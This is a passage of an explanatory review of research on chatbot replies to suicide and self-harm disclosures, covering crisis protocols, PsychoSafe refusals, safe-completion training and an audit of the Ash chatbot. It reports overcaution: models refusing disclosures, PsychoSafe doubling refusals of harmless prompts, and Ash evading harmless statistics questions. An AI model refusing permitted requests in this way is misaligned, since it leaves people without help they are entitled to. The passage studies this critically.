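The prompt's wording may be partly to blame, because it told models to let the labels guide their sensitivity but not to mention them explicitly. A model that applied this instruction too broadly would avoid naming the danger, and the judge would then flag the reply for inattention, the fault that increased most in Llama. The labels might have worked better without that instruction.

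Results were mixed on the other two sets of posts, where the label indicated only that human annotators had found self-harm. MedGemma's response risk fell from 45.8% to 26.1% on the collection for self-harm detectors. Gemma-3-27B's response risk rose from 24.3% to 67.4% on the X posts, mostly because it gave wrong information far more often. Errors across models included irrelevant or unreliable resources and unnecessary advice to escalate.

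The protocol alone significantly reduced response risk in 22 of 24 comparisons (eight models on three sets of posts). Both exceptions were on the X posts. Response risk for gpt-oss-20b fell from 14.8% to 7.4%, but with only 243 posts this could be due to chance. Gemini-3.8-Flash's risk barely changed, and its inattention rose from 7.8% to 15.2%. It may have sorted many of these posts into the standard level, where it was supposed to avoid mentioning suicide. When Goel and colleagues added the label, which set the level to elevated, Gemini's response risk fell to 2.1%.

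Labels also helped Phi-4-mini once it had the protocol's instructions. It still refused 10.7% of the Reddit posts with the protocol alone, but only 0.7% with the protocol and labels.

### Whether the lower scores mean better replies

Some of the improvement comes from how closely the protocol matches the checklist. A crisis-level reply contains two phone numbers and almost no other facts, so a judge has little to mark as wrong. The protocol requires the reply to name the danger, which prevents most flags for inattention, and to send the person to human help, which prevents a flag for failing to defer to professionals. Some researchers worked on both the protocol and the checklist, so the overlap isn't surprising.

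The short replies can't fully explain the lower risk, though. When Goel and colleagues combined the protocol with labels, posts from X and the self-harm collection got the elevated level, which allows some advice. Response risk on these posts was 2.1% to 6.6%, depending on the model, which is slightly higher than the 1.9% to 3.3% on the Reddit posts. Without the protocol, response risk on the X and self-harm posts was far higher, at 13% to 46%.

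The refusal judge classed nearly all of Llama's replies under the protocol as engaged, which offers some reassurance that people wouldn't find them dismissive. But a reply can pass with a single sentence about the person's situation, and the checklist doesn't cover whether the reply was too brief or made the person want to write back. Someone who has already tried a crisis line, or who takes a phone number as a sign that the chatbot is ending the conversation, may not be much comforted by one kind sentence before the number. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't establish whether people would feel supported or seek help.

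The model's reply to the next message could be a bigger problem. Suppose the writer answers, "I'm safe, but there's nobody I can call." If the model applies the protocol again, it will still treat the conversation as a crisis and give the writer the same phone numbers. A counselor would now listen, or help the writer think of somebody. The tests ended after one reply, so they couldn't detect this problem.

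They also used only disclosures. In Phi-4-mini, the protocol weakened the internal signal the model relies on to refuse harmful requests. A developer who adopts the protocol should therefore check that the model still withholds self-harm instructions when someone asks for them.

### Refusals with support built in

PsychoSafe, which Barmina and colleagues released in June 2026, starts with the dangerous request. The reply has four parts:

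1. a clear but supportive refusal
2. a brief calming or self-help step
3. a referral to suitable services
4. a short, hopeful closing.

The researchers paired 8,019 prompts from public safety tests with replies in this form. Of these prompts, 2,578 concern suicide and self-harm, and the rest concern drugs, weapons, violence and sexual crimes. They then tried two ways of getting Qwen3.5-27B to reply like this: a long system prompt with techniques and helplines for each subject, and fine-tuning (further training) on 7,019 of the pairs.

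An LLM judge scored replies to 500 other prompts, 100 for each subject. The fine-tuned model in the table had only a generic prompt.

| Criterion | Generic prompt | PsychoSafe prompt | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the request | 90.6% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Refers to outside help | 64.8% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| Uses psychological techniques (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Is relevant to the message (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 4.52 | 3.37 |
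| Overall (0 to 100) | 71.9 | 92.0 | 82.7 |

The prompt raised the overall score by about 20 points. Roughly three-quarters of that gain came from referrals and psychological techniques, both explicitly requested in the prompt. About a fifth came from relevance, which is more encouraging because a model can't make a reply relevant just by adding a standard paragraph.

Fine-tuning made replies less relevant, probably because the researchers wrote only 14 replies and reused them across all the prompts. The model learned the template but not when to use it. It treated some factual or harmless messages as crises, gave mismatched resources, and sometimes mistook victims and witnesses for people planning violence. Someone who described a homophobic attack could, in principle, get a reply about controlling their own anger.

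The score of 92.0 is a poor guide to how the model would answer a plain disclosure, because most of the prompts are unsafe requests and a quarter of the score depends on refusing. The researchers' example of a self-harm reply opens with "I'm not able to help with that request", which is reasonable when someone has asked for dangerous information. But if someone has only described wanting to die, that opening is an explicit refusal under Goel and colleagues' definitions, however kind the rest of the reply is.

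The PsychoSafe prompt also made the model refuse more harmless messages. On XSTest, the collection of harmless prompts that look dangerous, it raised refusals from 12.4% with the generic prompt to 24.0%. It also raised refusals of the truly harmful prompts, from 63.0% to 78.5%.

The fine-tuned model's results are harder to interpret. With no system prompt, it refused only 3.6% of XSTest's harmless prompts but also only 17.0% of the harmful ones. On SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 categories of harmful request, it complied with no requests. Barmina and colleagues suggest that it treats XSTest's harmful prompts as outside its five subjects, but many of SORRY-Bench's categories are also outside them. The two tests used different judges, and XSTest's, a general-purpose model with no special training for the task, may have mistaken some supportive refusals for help. If so, both XSTest refusal rates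 are too low.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) similarly keeps the refusal but steers the rest of the reply towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. This could improve replies to people who disclose distress and ask for something dangerous, but people who only disclose distress haven't made a request for the model to refuse.

### Rewarding help and safety together

OpenAI builds a similar balance into training with safe completion. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this method with refusal training, in which a model learns to judge the request and then either answer fully or refuse.

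When a model judges the request to decide whether to answer, the wording matters too much. OpenAI's o3, which had refusal training, answered a neutrally phrased technical question about igniting fireworks material but refused a blunter version that asked for the same information.

Safe-completion training has two stages. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, limited general guidance, and a polite refusal with a reason and alternatives. It then practices, and graders score each reply from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety. The reward is the product of the two:

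reward = helpfulness × safety

A reply can help directly, by doing what the person asked, or indirectly, by supporting their well-being. The table applies this distinction to the later message in which the writer whose brother had found out asked how to end their life. The scores are invented, and the last column simplifies refusal training by giving any complete refusal a 1.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Safe-completion reward | Refusal-training reward |
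|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the information | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Declines, then asks about the brother and tonight | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Responds warmly but gives away one risky detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0 |

Refusal training doesn't reward the third reply more than the second, while safe completion rewards it much more. Multiplying the two scores also matters, because averaging them would give the dangerous answer 0.50, almost as much as the bare refusal's 0.55.

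Nearly every ordinary reply to a plain disclosure is safe in that it contains nothing forbidden, so the reward depends almost entirely on the helpfulness grader's score. A grader that gives high scores to long lists of coping tips would train the model to write them, even though safety-planning research suggests that a generic list is unlikely to help.

The published results favor safe-completion training, but they don't cover suicide or self-harm. Yuan and colleagues tested models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users about illicit behavior, erotic content, hate speech and private information. Their cleanest comparison was between two models that differed only in their safety training. Human reviewers judged 90% of the safe-completion model's replies safe, against 87% for the other model. The reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the other model more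 helpful 30% of the time; the rest were ties.

Mistakes also became less serious. On prompts about dangerous biology, 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's. The models differ in many other ways, so safe completion may explain only part of the difference. OpenAI says in its GPT-5 documentation that it used the method across the GPT-5 models.

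Some of the rules in the study would do harm if a developer applied them to suicidal users. Under OpenAI's policy on illicit behavior, a model should disengage and politely refuse when someone clearly states an intention to do harm. That makes sense when someone wants to blow up a building, but a person who intends to die needs the model to keep talking with them. OpenAI's separate guidance on mental health does call for support.

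The study's test of helpfulness has a similar problem, because it measures progress towards the user's *stated* goal. A reply that offers only general guidance on well-being gets 2 out of 4. A very kind reply to someone who asked how to die could therefore score badly, even though it would count as helpful under the broader definition used in training.

### OpenAI's clinician-guided update

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. More than 170 mental health experts contributed, partly by writing ideal responses and rating the model's replies. OpenAI estimated that replies about suicide and self-harm fell short of its standards 65% less often after the update. In difficult conversations, experts found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o.

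The rise from 77% to 91% on OpenAI's automated test fits this estimate fairly well, because the failure rate fell from 23% to 9%, or by about 61%. OpenAI produced all these figures and also wrote the standards. Its experts agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable, so a different panel might have reached a noticeably different score.

OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, did worse than GPT-5 on at least one outside test. Stamatis and colleagues gave both models ten prompts about suicide and self-harm that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had written to test safe completion. GPT-5.1's rate of harmful replies was 44%, compared with 12% for GPT-5. After a second message with an innocent-sounding excuse, the rates rose to 54% and 13%. GPT-5.2's rate of 29% on the original prompts is less certain, because it doesn't match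 the significance test published beside it.

Only ten prompts revealed a large difference between two consecutive models, so developers need to repeat their tests with every release. These results don't show that the October update failed in ChatGPT, where other safeguards also apply. Transluce's much larger evaluation in August 2026 found a more encouraging long-term trend.

### Explaining a limit in stages

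Ni and Yang designed a slower kind of refusal, which they call the Compassionate Completion Standard. The chatbot explains early on that it has safety rules. If a message later triggers one, it continues the conversation by first acknowledging the person's feelings. It then explains the limit in plain language and offers two to four safe options, such as a calming exercise, a draft message to a friend or a planned call to a helpline. Later stages include taking responsibility for the limit, working out the next step with the person, checking that they agree with it, and making clear that they can come back.

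Ni and Yang present the design as a hypothesis and published no test of it. They disclose that Ni founded a company that explores human–AI interaction in education and mental health.

Parts of the design address complaints that users have made in interviews. The suggested line "These limits are about how I'm designed, not about you" could reduce the shame some people feel after a refusal. Offering a choice is also sensible, because people in crisis often feel they have lost control.

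The main weakness is that the sample lines include no question about whether the person is thinking about suicide or is safe right now. A chatbot could go through every stage, draft a text message and invite the person back tomorrow without learning that they planned to die tonight. Some of the wording also draws attention to the chatbot, which mentions its safety rules and then asks how that feels to hear. A person in crisis has more urgent things to talk about.

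The design would be better with fewer stages. A direct question about suicide should come near the beginning, and the explanation of the limit should appear only when there is something to withhold. Someone who discloses suicidal thoughts without making a dangerous request doesn't need to hear about a limit.

### An audit of 20,000 real conversations

Most tests of these remedies use single messages that researchers wrote or collected. In January 2026, Stamatis and colleagues instead examined 20,000 real conversations with the mental health chatbot Ash, from users who had agreed to share their data. Four of the six authors, including the first and last, work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. A fifth, at New York University, had already co-written a favorable study of Ash with one of those four. The company had an obvious interest in a low failure rate, though that doesn't make the results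 wrong.

Ash has two layers of protection. The main model can respond to danger and give crisis resources. Separately, a classifier scans the user's messages in two stages. The first stage flags anything that might indicate risk, and the second, a slower language model, checks those flags for false alarms. If the second stage confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the main model's replies more closely for up to five turns.

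The banner doesn't depend on the main model, so the conversation can continue normally beside it. Someone who mentions an old suicide attempt can see a helpline number and still get a reply about what is troubling them today. This is better than the crisis level of Goel and colleagues' protocol, where they would get a short referral and no advice.

To look for failures, the researchers had an LLM judge read every conversation four times. Psychologists then reviewed the conversations that the judge flagged but the classifier missed.

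| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 |
| Also caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Missed by the classifier, with risk confirmed by psychologists | 45 | 35 |
| Of these, no crisis resources from the main model either | 3 | 0 |

All three failures involved non-suicidal self-injury. The researchers report a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 flagged conversations, but many of the 800 turned out to contain no risk. At most 536 contained risk, counting everything the classifier caught and the 80 further cases the psychologists confirmed. The failure rate among conversations with risk was therefore at least 0.56%, which is still low. The classifier alone missed at least 15% of these conversations, but the main model gave resources in nearly all of the ones the classifier missed, which is good evidence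 for having two layers.

The true failure rate could be much higher than the reported rate, which the researchers call a lower bound. Nobody reviewed a sample of the 19,200 conversations that the judge didn't flag. If one in 200 of them contained a risk that both the judge and Ash had missed, that would add 96 failures to the three the researchers found. Some misses are likely because, under the judge's instructions, a firm statement that the person won't act is a strong reason not to flag, even when the person also has passive thoughts of death. The researchers also raised the threshold for review for the December conversations, sending psychologists only those the judge had flagged in at least three of its four readings, instead of at least one. This may partly explain why they found no failures that month.

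The audit checked only whether crisis resources appeared. It didn't measure whether the replies were kind, accurate or free of harmful content, or how many people got a crisis banner they didn't need. Ash also gave evasive answers to harmless questions about suicide statistics.

One of the three failures shows how little one can learn about a conversation by checking for a hotline number. A user told Ash about an urge to self-harm, and afterwards left a comment that the urge had gone away after talking. The audit counted the conversation as a failure because Ash didn't give crisis resources that day, though it had given them a week earlier and did so again three days later.
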